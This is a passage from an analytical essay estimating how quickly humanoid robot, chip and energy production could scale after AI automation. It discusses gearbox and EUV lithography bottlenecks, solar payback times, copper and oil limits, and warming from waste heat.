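They estimate that building these factories would take about 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people. With the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet of factory would need almost 800,000. The authors expect large plants to use workers more efficiently, but even 800,000 would be a small part of a large country's manufacturing workforce. A shortage of workers to assemble robots therefore looks unlikely to limit production much.

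Factory space takes longer to add. New plants would take at least six to nine months to start producing in China, and two years or more in the West. American companies could save time by refitting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

### Why gearboxes run short first

A humanoid needs a precision reducer at every major joint, typically 20 to 40 of these gearboxes in all.

Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each important part by the number that one robot needs. This gives the number of robots that each part's current supply could support per year if robot makers bought all of it.

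| Part | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's angle | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | – |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
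| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which humanoids use in heavily loaded joints such as the hips, and about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which many use in the elbows. One humanoid design needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the world's entire output of either type would supply only 500,000 of these robots a year. Output of strain wave reducers, which fit into wrists and other tight spaces, would supply slightly more. Other parts are so common that robots would hardly affect the market. For example, a million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories already make.

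Real limits would be tighter than the table suggests, because makers of industrial arms and other machines want the same reducers. More skilful hands would tighten them further. The humanoid in this calculation has fairly simple hands, while Tesla's current Optimus has an estimated 50 actuators (motors combined with their gearing) per hand. If most of the industry copied that design, reducer demand per robot could triple or more. Actuators already account for 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*.

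The limit is closer than it was when the study came out. Humanoid output in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about 64,000 a year, so it had to grow less than eightfold to reach 500,000, compared with 30-fold in 2025. If output doubled every eight months, it would get there in two years. But Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. In a surge, they think it could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Chinese gearbox makers accept low profit margins and work close to their customers, which helps them improve designs quickly.

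### What the world could make by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière then imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and estimate yearly production three years later.

| Robot | Clearly achievable | Harder but plausible | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million only if things went unusually well |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
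| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion, which looks hard |

Multiplying past growth by the wartime speed-ups gives between 10 and 30 million humanoids. The final estimate is lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years of full-speed production. Drone production could increase sooner, since manufacturers can assemble drones without specially built factories.

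The bottom of the humanoid range seems cautious. Bank of America already expects 1.2 million humanoids a year by 2030 without assuming a sudden leap in ability, and the research firm IDC expects 750,000, according to Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)*. The top depends mostly on a guess that gearbox makers could expand 30-fold. The study gives reasons for this guess but no precedent.

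Even the plausible figure of 10 million robots a year is small next to the human workforce. If each robot did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, a year's production would replace 40 million workers, a little over 1% of the roughly 3.5 billion people with jobs. Matching the whole workforce at that rate would take almost 90 years. Robots could therefore transform the world's physical work within a decade or two only if production kept growing steeply after 2030.

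### Converting car plants

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a much higher estimate, based on rough calculations. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 1,500 kilograms each, for a total of 135 billion kilograms. If car plants could produce half that weight in humanoid robots, at about 80 kilograms each, they would make around 850 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years.

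He is thinking of how car makers switched to building planes and tanks during wartime. He expects expansion to take much longer without car plants. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would take 17 years to reach a billion a year.

Todd's figure is about a hundred times what Denain and Rivière consider plausible by 2030, mostly because Todd measures capacity by weight. Car plants have plenty of floor space, presses and trained staff, but not the gearbox supply that humanoids need, because an electric car usually needs one simple gearbox and a humanoid needs dozens of precise ones. A billion humanoids a year would take 6 billion planetary reducers (a type of gearbox), 2,000 times current output. Todd does warn that a single part, such as a sensor, might limit production.

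A reader of Todd's essay objected that factories depend on whole regions of suppliers and that workers still build precise, many-jointed machines by hand, and expected scaling up to take 20 years. Chinese companies have since made tens of thousands of humanoids, so the claim about hand-building no longer holds, at least for simple models. The argument about suppliers is stronger. *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian report by Таралеж that draws on Euronews, reports that Elon Musk has said Tesla's Optimus will be hard to mass-produce because nearly all its parts are new and have no supply chain.

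Todd also expects costs to fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production would then cut the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to about $10,000. Early evidence suggests a slower decline. According to IDC, shipments in the first half of 2026 were 5.3 times those of a year earlier, while the average price fell from $37,000 to $29,600, or about 9% per doubling of shipments. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would cut prices by only about 60%. The average also depends on which models people buy, so one year's change isn't conclusive.

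### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run everything. They largely set aside the possibility that robots help to make more robots, which is the process that matters most for an industrial explosion. They expect it to become important only after the first few waves of production, when capable robots could speed up factory construction, make parts, and provide data for training later robots. They also don't model what very capable AI managers might do. Todd guesses that a superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as historical cases, but he gives no calculation.

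The Chinese company UBTech has opened a factory where humanoids assemble other humanoids, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026). By itself, replacing assembly workers would barely raise output, because assembly has not been short of workers. Denain and Rivière's estimates imply that building and running enough factories to make 10 million humanoids a year would take at most 160,000 people. Those factories would make 160,000 robots in six days.

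Robots would make more difference in the industries that supply the factories. They could build gearbox plants around the clock, work in the mines and steel mills that those plants depend on, and make the precision machines that cut the gears. Each of these steps has its own construction lag. A gearbox maker might need a new grinding machine before it could expand, and the company that makes grinding machines might need a new building. Working through the chain could take several years the first time, even if each plant took only nine months. After that, builders could expand every link at once, and the lag formula would better predict how fast the whole system could grow.

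## Scaling up chip fabrication

A shortage of gearboxes might delay the first robots, but a shortage of advanced chips is more likely to be a limit that money and labour could not quickly remove. The AI systems that would replace workers run on chips that only a few companies can make. Chip factories, or fabs, take years to build, and the most advanced ones all depend on printing machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

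Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in a March 2026 interview that chips were again becoming the main obstacle to more AI computing, after a period when power and data centres were scarcer. A fab takes two or three years to build, while a data centre can take less than one. Chipmakers met much of the early demand for AI by switching capacity away from phones and PCs, but they have little left to switch. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, is already the largest customer of both TSMC, the leading maker of advanced processors, and SK Hynix, the largest memory maker. Patel said that when Google asked TSMC for more chips, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026.

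### From building site to working chips

A fab starts with a shell and a clean room, where filters remove nearly all dust because a single particle can ruin a chip. Patel says the air in a clean room changes completely every three seconds. A large fab has 40,000 square metres of clean room and takes 30–40 million hours of construction work, according to figures from the fab builder Exyte reported in Semiconductor Digest.

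The chipmaker then installs about 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections for power, gases and other supplies. The largest machines take many months. ASML builds and tests each one in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then reassembles it and tests it again.

The next step is process qualification, in which engineers run test wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, and adjust the machines until the finished chips work reliably. An advanced wafer goes through thousands of steps, including about 70 rounds of printing. Binder assumes this takes 90 days, based on figures from TSMC and Intel. A change to an early step can therefore take months to show up in finished chips, although engineers can inspect wafers along the way. Binder also assumes that AGI could cut production times to about a third. That may be possible, since wafers spend much of their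 time waiting for machines, but shorter queues would require more spare machines.

Output then depends on yield, the share of chips that work. In the simplest model, defects land at random and any defect ruins a chip, so

yield = exp(−*AD*)

where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre. The largest chip that today's standard machines can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 8.6 square centimetres. If a new fab had 0.5 defects per square centimetre, only 1.4% of these chips would work. Reducing defects to 0.1 would raise the yield to 42%, giving 31 times as many good chips from the same wafers. A chip of one square centimetre would improve only from 61% to 90%. Real AI chips do better than this because designers include spare circuits, and a fab that copies a working process starts with fewer defects. But a newly finished fab can still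 be far from full output.

### Construction times by region

Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives Exyte's estimates of how long a fab takes to build.

| Region | Design and permits before construction | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |
| Europe | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
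| United States | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |

Exyte's comparison has no figure for China, but Semiconductor Digest puts China close behind Taiwan, which suggests a total of around two years or slightly less. The American total is twice Taiwan's because permits take longer in the US and builders there don't work around the clock.

These times end when the builder hands over the fab, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, so they exclude the ramp-up to full output. Construction alone looks manageable, because if builders spent evenly over Taiwan's 13 months, the money would be tied up for an average of six and a half months, close to the six months Binder assumes for structures. Chip fabs differ most from ordinary factories in tool installation and yield.

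### The machine that only ASML makes

To print a circuit, a fab coats a wafer with a chemical that changes when light hits it, then shines light onto it in a pattern set by a stencil called a mask. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines for chipmakers, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Patel puts the price at $300–400 million each.

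The light source, which ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego, drops tiny beads of tin and hits each three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the tin into the right shape, and the third makes it give off EUV light. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that direct this light, coating each with many extremely thin layers. A defect in a layer or a slight error in curvature can make a mirror useless. Two stages carry the mask and the wafer in opposite directions, and successive layers of the chip must line up to within about three nanometres.

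Patel thinks that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on these optics, and that more than ten thousand suppliers contribute directly or indirectly to ASML's machines. Such specialised skills take a long time to teach. AGI could help with design and fault-finding, and its copies would not need to be trained one by one. But nobody knows how quickly robots could learn to make the mirrors.

Money is less of an obstacle. A gigawatt of AI data centres costs about $50 billion, and Patel calculates that the EUV machines needed to make its chips in a year cost about $1.2 billion. Tripling the price of those machines would add less than 5% to the total cost, even if buyers charged the whole price to a single year's chips. ASML and its suppliers could therefore earn much more by expanding. Patel says they have held back because they remember earlier slumps and expect less growth in demand than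 AI companies do.

### How long doubling the machines would take

In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity to make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) converts these plans into the shipments below. Patel estimates that chipmakers had 250–300 EUV machines in early 2026, so the last column starts from 275.

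| Year | Machines shipped | Machines installed by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | about 275 |
| 2026 | about 65 | 340 |
| 2027 | about 85 | 425 |
| 2028 | about 110 | 535 |

If output rises in proportion to the number of machines, doubling leading-edge output would require another 275 machines. Shipping that many would take more than six years at the 2025 rate, or slightly over three years, until early 2029, under ASML's plans. The new machines would also need fabs to house them.

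Better machines could shorten this. ASML plans to introduce a model in early 2027 that handles 260 wafers an hour, up from 230, and it sells upgrades for machines already in use. If each new machine did 50% more work than the average old one, doubling capacity would require about 183 new machines, which ASML would have shipped by spring 2028. But newer kinds of chip tend to need more EUV layers, which offsets some of the gain.

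ASML could be making a little over 100 machines a year in 2028. Patel said in March that even a very aggressive expansion would bring output only to that level by the end of the decade. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of ASML's July call with investors, says the increases don't require new clean rooms. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML also began building a second major campus in Eindhoven in September.

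Chipmakers are investing heavily. TSMC spent about $100 billion over three years, and ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, about 36% more than in 2025. Yet in October ASML said its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would still not meet demand. Some customers wanted to place orders for 2030.

### Memory and packaging

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips to exchange data with a processor quickly. One stack of the latest type moves about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory attached along the same length of the processor's edge would move 0.06 to 0.13 terabytes a second, leaving the processor idle much of the time. But HBM stores only a quarter to a third as much data per wafer as ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for AI displaces three to four gigabytes for phones and PCs.

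Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. Patel says that memory prices have since tripled and that memory accounts for about 30% of large technology companies' capital spending in 2026. He forecasts that phone makers will sell 500–600 million phones in 2027, down from about 1.1 billion a year, mostly because the cost of memory will make cheap models too expensive. He doesn't expect new fabs to help much before late 2027 or 2028.

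Memory makers lack space for more machines, so the supply of EUV machines does not yet limit them. That could change, because advanced memory also uses EUV, and memory makers will increasingly compete with processor makers for the same machines. ASML expects its sales to memory makers to rise by about 75% in 2026, and on its July call it attributed this growth to both HBM and ordinary memory.

Advanced packaging, which joins processors and HBM into a single unit, was the main shortage a few years ago. The shortage eased because packaging is much simpler than making the chips. This suggests that shortages of parts like gearboxes could also ease, but it is weaker evidence for EUV machines.

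### Can more spending make up for long lead times?

In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that building more capacity can compensate for long lead times. The reader answered that this depends on whether huge spending can expand such a complex industry fast enough, and that the limit might appear at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that the broad sectors in his analysis might hide a problem.

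Binder's argument holds up well for an economy that is already growing steadily. If the economy doubles every 14 months, a three-year wait multiplies the capital that a fab effectively ties up by 2^(36/14), or about six. If chipmaking would need 1% of all capital with no wait, it needs about 6% with the wait, and the economy takes between 14 and 15 months to double. Even if chipmaking would need 3% with no wait, the doubling time would stay under 16 months.

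Annual doubling assumes that every supplier has already learned to grow that fast, which is the point in question. To double the number of EUV machines every year from 275, ASML would have to ship 275 in the first year, 550 in the second, 1,100 in the third and 2,200 in the fourth. Shipments would be about four times ASML's 2026 output in the first year and 34 times in the fourth.

Denain and Rivière's wartime speed-ups, of 1.4 to 2.2 times, give a rough idea of what an emergency effort might do. Applied to ASML's planned 30% growth, they would double output every 8 to 14 months, taking ASML from 110 machines in 2028 to 2,200 a year in three to five years. But tanks and fighter planes were far simpler than ASML's machines, and the 30% already reflects a surge in demand. The reader's objection is therefore strong for the first several years of an industrial explosion, after which Binder's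 reply becomes strong.

### How much work the chips could do

A shortage of chips would slow physical growth only if machines needed more computing than fabs could supply. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data centres using Rubin, Nvidia's latest chip, requires about 2 million EUV exposures, nearly half of them for memory and supporting chips. He assumes that an EUV lithography machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives about 590,000 exposures a year. Making a gigawatt's worth of chips in a year therefore takes about three and a half EUV machines. The roughly 700 EUV machines he expects by 2030 could supply 200 gigawatts of new chips a year if all of them were used for AI.

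That may be too low, since ASML rates its current machine at 230 wafers an hour. The rating assumes a fixed dose of light, and many layers need a higher one, so the true capacity probably lies in between.

Binder's servers draw about 12 kilowatts and replace about 130 workers each, so a gigawatt of servers would replace about 11 million workers, and 200 gigawatts would replace over two billion. The 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible would replace 40 million workers and need less than four gigawatts of servers, so gearboxes would run short long before chips did.

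The answer reverses if AGI needs a hundred times as much computing, a figure within Carlsmith's plausible range. The same humanoids would then need about 370 gigawatts of chips, nearly two years of output from all the world's EUV machines. AI companies would also want chips for research and office work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, about a quarter of Patel's total for the whole industry.

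### Falling back on older chips

Fabs can also make AI chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which prints coarser patterns. ASML can make about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026, twice its EUV capacity. China already uses ASML's DUV machines to make chips two or three generations behind the best. Patel expects China to build DUV machines entirely on its own by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he says that number is a wild guess.

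Patel's interviewer pointed out that Nvidia's A100 chip performs about a third as many calculations per second as the much newer B100 at the same numerical precision. Patel replied that the real gap is wider. A large AI model runs on many chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one, so spreading the work over more, weaker chips wastes time. As evidence, he cited a roughly 20-fold difference between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips when running some models at high speed.

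But Hopper and Blackwell come from the same generation of manufacturing, as Patel noted. The 20-fold gap mostly reflects better design and networking, and engineers could bring some of those improvements to older kinds of chip. Patel accepts that companies might turn to these older chips if computing became valuable enough.

Older chips that cost ten times as much for the same work would slow growth less than Binder's pessimistic case, which also makes robots ten times as expensive. However, the older chips would also use more electricity.

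### The falling cost of a given skill

Developers keep finding ways to get the same AI performance from less computing. If the economy doubles every *T* years and the computing needed for a given job halves every *H* years, the total amount of computing has to grow at the continuous rate

ln 2 × (1/*T* − 1/*H*)

With *T* at 14 months and *H* at one year, the required growth in computing is negative, so the economy could keep growing while only replacing worn-out chips. If efficiency improved half as fast, computing would have to grow about 28% a year. ASML plans to expand the number of EUV machines by about 25% a year, not counting their higher speed.

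This is the best reason to doubt that chips would hold back an industrial explosion for long. Binder relies on it too, even in the case where computing costs are a thousand times higher than he assumes. But past gains may not continue, and companies have often used them to run more capable AI instead of buying fewer chips. Physical growth would also require ordinary chips for motors and sensors, and more efficient AI would not reduce how many are needed. Most of these chips can be made without EUV, so chipmakers could expand production without waiting for ASML's scarcest machines.

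## Energy, minerals and waste heat

Every machine takes energy to make, and so does the equipment that supplies the energy. Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days.

Payback time caps growth. Suppose an economy used all its solar power to make more panels. A thousand panels would yield 10,000 megajoules a day, enough to make another hundred, so the stock could grow by at most a tenth each day. In general,

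*g* ≤ 1 / payback time

With compounding, the stock of panels would double in about seven days. Free robots and land would not raise this maximum growth rate. An economy that used only half its power to make panels could grow only half as fast.

### Payback times today

Today's solar panels take about a year, depending on location, to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and they last about 20 years, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), from the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE. If all that energy went into making more panels, the stock could double every eight months at best. The same Chinese-made rooftop system recovers its energy in 0.44 years in India but takes 1.42 years in Canada, according to pv magazine India's *India offers fastest energy payback on silicon solar rooftop systems* (2021). These times have fallen partly because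 manufacturers cut the silicon in each watt of capacity from 16 grams in 2004 to about 2 grams in 2024, according to an earlier edition of *Photovoltaics Report*.

These figures make solar power look slightly better than it is. Payback studies usually leave out batteries, long power lines and the panel factories. They also tend to count each unit of solar electricity as the larger amount of fuel energy a power station would have burned to make it.

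Binder calculates payback times for whole sectors from the US input-output accounts. He defines a sector's payback time as how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need from it.

| Sector | Payback on today's mix of fuels | Payback in an all-electric economy on today's solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
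| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

Energy is the slowest sector in both cases, but it limits growth much more in an all-electric economy. A 41-day payback would by itself allow a growth rate of 9 per year, far above the overall rate of 1.15, and even free energy would raise the overall rate only to about 1.5. (The 1.15 is higher than Binder's earlier 0.79 because this calculation excludes equipment that exists only to serve human workers.) With solar panels, the 1.6-year payback caps growth at 0.64 per year, and the need to build everything else lowers it to 0.48, a doubling every 17 months. Binder thinks engineers could design solar systems that pay back in days, but nobody makes them yet.

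### Giving up fossil fuels

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also tests several power sources in the original model, where growth on fossil fuels is 0.79. One unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel because electric motors waste less energy than engines. Total electricity use rises by 42%.

| Power source | Growth at 2023 costs | At projected 2030 costs | At projected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
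| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Binder's headline rate of 0.59 includes a much smaller slowdown than this. He accounts for costlier energy by doubling the capital that mining and fuel extraction need, which lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.70 before construction delays. Using solar with batteries instead lowers it to 0.45. Similar delays would reduce that to roughly 0.40, or a doubling every 21 months. In his later essay, Binder similarly expects an all-electric economy to double in closer to two years than one.

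A reader of the series objected that four hours of batteries are not nearly enough to make solar power reliable. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive. Factories could instead run only in daylight, but idle machines slow growth too, and the metal in an aluminium smelter solidifies if the power is off for more than a few hours. Nuclear plants avoid the storage problem, but they typically take more than five years to build, even in China, and the rates in the table leave out construction time.

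### Power for data centres

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that its use has been growing about 15% a year, though the underlying data cover data centres of every kind. The paper projects that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. If other demand keeps growing at the 3% a year the paper cites, the date is nearer 2060.

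Connecting to the grid is a large part of the present difficulty. Developers of American power plants completed in 2023 had typically requested a connection about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Data centre developers can build their own gas plants, but by early 2026 the main makers of large gas turbines had sold most of their output through 2028 and were taking reservations for 2029 and 2030. In mid-2025, the wait for a large power transformer was about two and a half years, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

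Like the shortage of gearboxes, these waits would delay the start of an industrial explosion more than they would slow it later. Computing's power needs are also manageable. Patel thinks the industry could make 200 gigawatts of chips in a year by 2030. If those chips ran constantly, they would use about 1.75 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, a sixth of the electricity China used in 2025. Most of the extra power in a fast-growing economy would go to heavy industry.

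### Iron, aluminium and copper

Mining companies tend to dig the richest deposits first. Binder assumes that the equipment needed per tonne of metal rises in inverse proportion to the ore's grade, which is the share of the ore that is metal. If the grade halves, a mine must process twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Smelting costs stay about the same, because mines concentrate their ore to a standard grade before smelting it. The table shows how much mining equipment each tonne of metal would need in a larger economy, as a multiple of today's amount.

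| Metal | Economy 2 times today's | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Even the poorest iron ores mined contain about half as much iron as the best. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and its supply depends mainly on electricity, since smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours. Dysprosium, which helps the magnets in motors withstand heat, is harder to obtain. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so producing one tonne means mining and processing 50 to 100 tonnes of them.

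Copper is the most important of the difficult metals. Average ore grades have fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the stock of equipment would take roughly that much again. The next ore to be mined would contain about 0.37% copper once the economy had doubled, 0.25% at five times its present size and 0.15% at ten times. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains that miners can sort from crushed rock, and extracting it would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

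Binder's rule may overstate how much energy use rises as ore grades fall. Grades at Chilean copper mines fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013, and the mines' energy use rose by 46%. But copper output also rose by about 30%, so energy use per tonne of copper rose by only about 12%. The rule would predict an increase of a third for mining and crushing alone.

The total amount of copper is a bigger problem. An economy with ten times today's equipment would contain about 8 billion tonnes if it used copper as freely as today's does. Building it would require mining more than 7 billion tonnes, but geologists estimate that only 5 to 6 billion remain, including undiscovered deposits. The rate of mining would become a problem even sooner. Doubling the world's stock of copper in 14 months would take about 30 times the present mine output of 23 million tonnes a year, and a new mine often takes more than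 a decade to go from discovery to production. Copper may run short even without an industrial explosion. Fortune reported that S&P Global warned in January 2026 that a coming shortage was a "systemic risk" to the economy.

Manufacturers would therefore have to use less copper, mostly by switching to aluminium. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines are already aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger than those wound with copper. The extra size is awkward inside a robot's joint but acceptable in most factories.

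### Why costlier mining slows growth so little

Mining is only about 1% of output, Binder notes. His results roughly follow a simple rule. Suppose an industry and its suppliers tie up a share *c* of the economy's capital, and the industry comes to need *m* times as much. Growth then falls from *g* to about

*g* / (1 + *c*(*m* − 1))

For the sector that mines copper, nickel, lead and zinc, *c* is about 0.26%. If the sector's capital needs rose tenfold, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. For oil and gas, *c* is nearly a tenth, and a tenfold rise would cut growth to 0.41. With realistic increases for every metal, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that costlier mining would lower the growth rate by about 0.02.

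The rule holds only if more equipment yields more metal. When mines can't expand fast enough, factories that need a metal stand idle even if it is a small share of their costs, just as they would without gearboxes. Copper could run short in this way in the first few years. Later, mines could expand along with everything else, and designers would have had time to switch to aluminium.

### Gold and silver

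Another reader of Binder's series calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. The cost would certainly be enormous. *Producing metals from common rock*, which models this process for gold, describes the energy required as tending to infinity as the ore grade approaches zero.

Industry needs little gold. Electronics and other technology used about 326 tonnes in 2024, according to the trade magazine The Driller (2025), less than a tenth of what mines produced. People, banks and governments hold more than 200,000 tonnes as jewellery, bars and coins. This stock would last 60 years even if industry used ten times as much as now.

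Silver matters more, because solar panels use it. At mid-2025 prices, silver made up 14% of a panel's production cost, and the price of silver later doubled, according to the blogger The Honest Sorcerer in *Silver*. Manufacturers can replace silver with copper, but this takes new investment and makes the panels perform slightly worse. Scarce silver would make a solar build-out more expensive but probably wouldn't stop it.

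### Oil and carbon emissions

Oil is the only resource Binder expects to run truly short. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that about a third of the oil extracted so far, some 500 billion barrels, went into building today's equipment and structures. At that rate, if oil were used for nothing else, the remaining supply could build three more sets, enough for an economy four times its present size. Including transport and other uses during construction, he estimates that the first doubling would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. If each further set took as much, the oil would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times its present size.

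A reader pointed out that companies can also turn coal and natural gas into liquid fuel. Binder replied that his limit applies only to today's production methods. He estimates that gas would begin to run short once the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and that coal would last far longer.

Climate change would make burning that much coal disastrous long before the coal ran out. Fossil fuels release about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each trillion tonnes warms the Earth by about 0.45°C. If emissions doubled every 14 months along with output, they would add about half a degree of warming within five years, a total of one degree within six, and another degree in the 14 months after that. High temperatures would not stop the machines, so carbon emissions would limit growth only if people decided to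 limit it because of them.

### Waste heat

Replacing coal with nuclear power or fusion would end the carbon emissions but not the waste heat, because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 633 exajoules a year, according to Nachtrieb and Smith. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or about 3.8 million exajoules a year, which is about 6,000 times human energy use. After twelve or thirteen doublings of energy use, people would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

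The Earth would become much too hot before then. A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. From this, Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming that waste heat causes. With *Q* for the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, their formula amounts to

Δ*T* = *T* × [(1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4) − 1]

where *F* is absorbed sunlight, about 238 watts per square metre, and *T* is the present average temperature, about 288 kelvin. Today *Q* is only about 0.04 watts per square metre, which causes 0.012°C of warming. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) gives the same figure using a different model. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

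| Doublings of energy use | Multiple of today's use | Warming from waste heat | Time if use doubles every 14 months | Time at the average growth since 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.4°C | 6 years | 160 years |
| 6 | 64 | 0.8°C | 7 years | 190 years |
| 7 | 128 | 1.5°C | 8 years | 230 years |
| 8 | 256 | 3°C | 9 years | 260 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11°C | 12 years | 320 years |

Waste heat alone would therefore add a degree after six or seven doublings. It might take fewer, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the heat trapped by extra water vapour in warmer air. In one comparison by Balbi and Lingam, their formula gives 0.36°C where climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54°C. If the climate responded to waste heat as strongly as most scientists expect it to respond to carbon dioxide, five doublings would eventually add a degree. The oceans would delay much of this warming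 by decades, so a very fast-growing economy could pass the limit before anyone felt the full effect.

Earlier writers saw waste heat as a distant concern because they assumed much slower growth. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) puts 3°C of warming a few hundred years away, which matches the last column of the table. An automated economy that doubled every 14 months would reach 3°C in about nine years. Epoch AI's suggestion that energy use could expand a thousandfold looks too high, at least on Earth, since the table implies that such an increase would cause about 11°C of warming.

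Solar power causes less heating than nuclear or coal power, because panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Suppose the ground reflects 30% of sunlight, and panels reflect 10% and turn 25% into electricity. Each unit of electricity adds 0.8 units of heat. A nuclear or coal plant adds about three units, since it turns only about a third of its heat into electricity. Solar power would therefore allow roughly two more doublings of electricity output for the same warming, and more if the panels covered dark ground.

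Land would become scarce at about the same time. If panels yield 40 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, covering 1% of the world's land would supply about 60 terawatts, three times today's total energy use. After eight doublings of today's energy use, panels would have to cover most of the world's land. An economy of that size could keep growing only by using energy more efficiently or moving industry into space.

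## The first ten years after automation

If machines became able to do every job tomorrow, output would at first take longer than 14 months to double. The 14-month figure applies to an economy that has already shifted towards heavy industry, and the United States produces too few machine tools and too little metal and electricity to equip all the new factories at once. Early growth would have to come from getting more out of existing workers and plants, and from using the few spare machines to make more machines.

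### AI-directed workers

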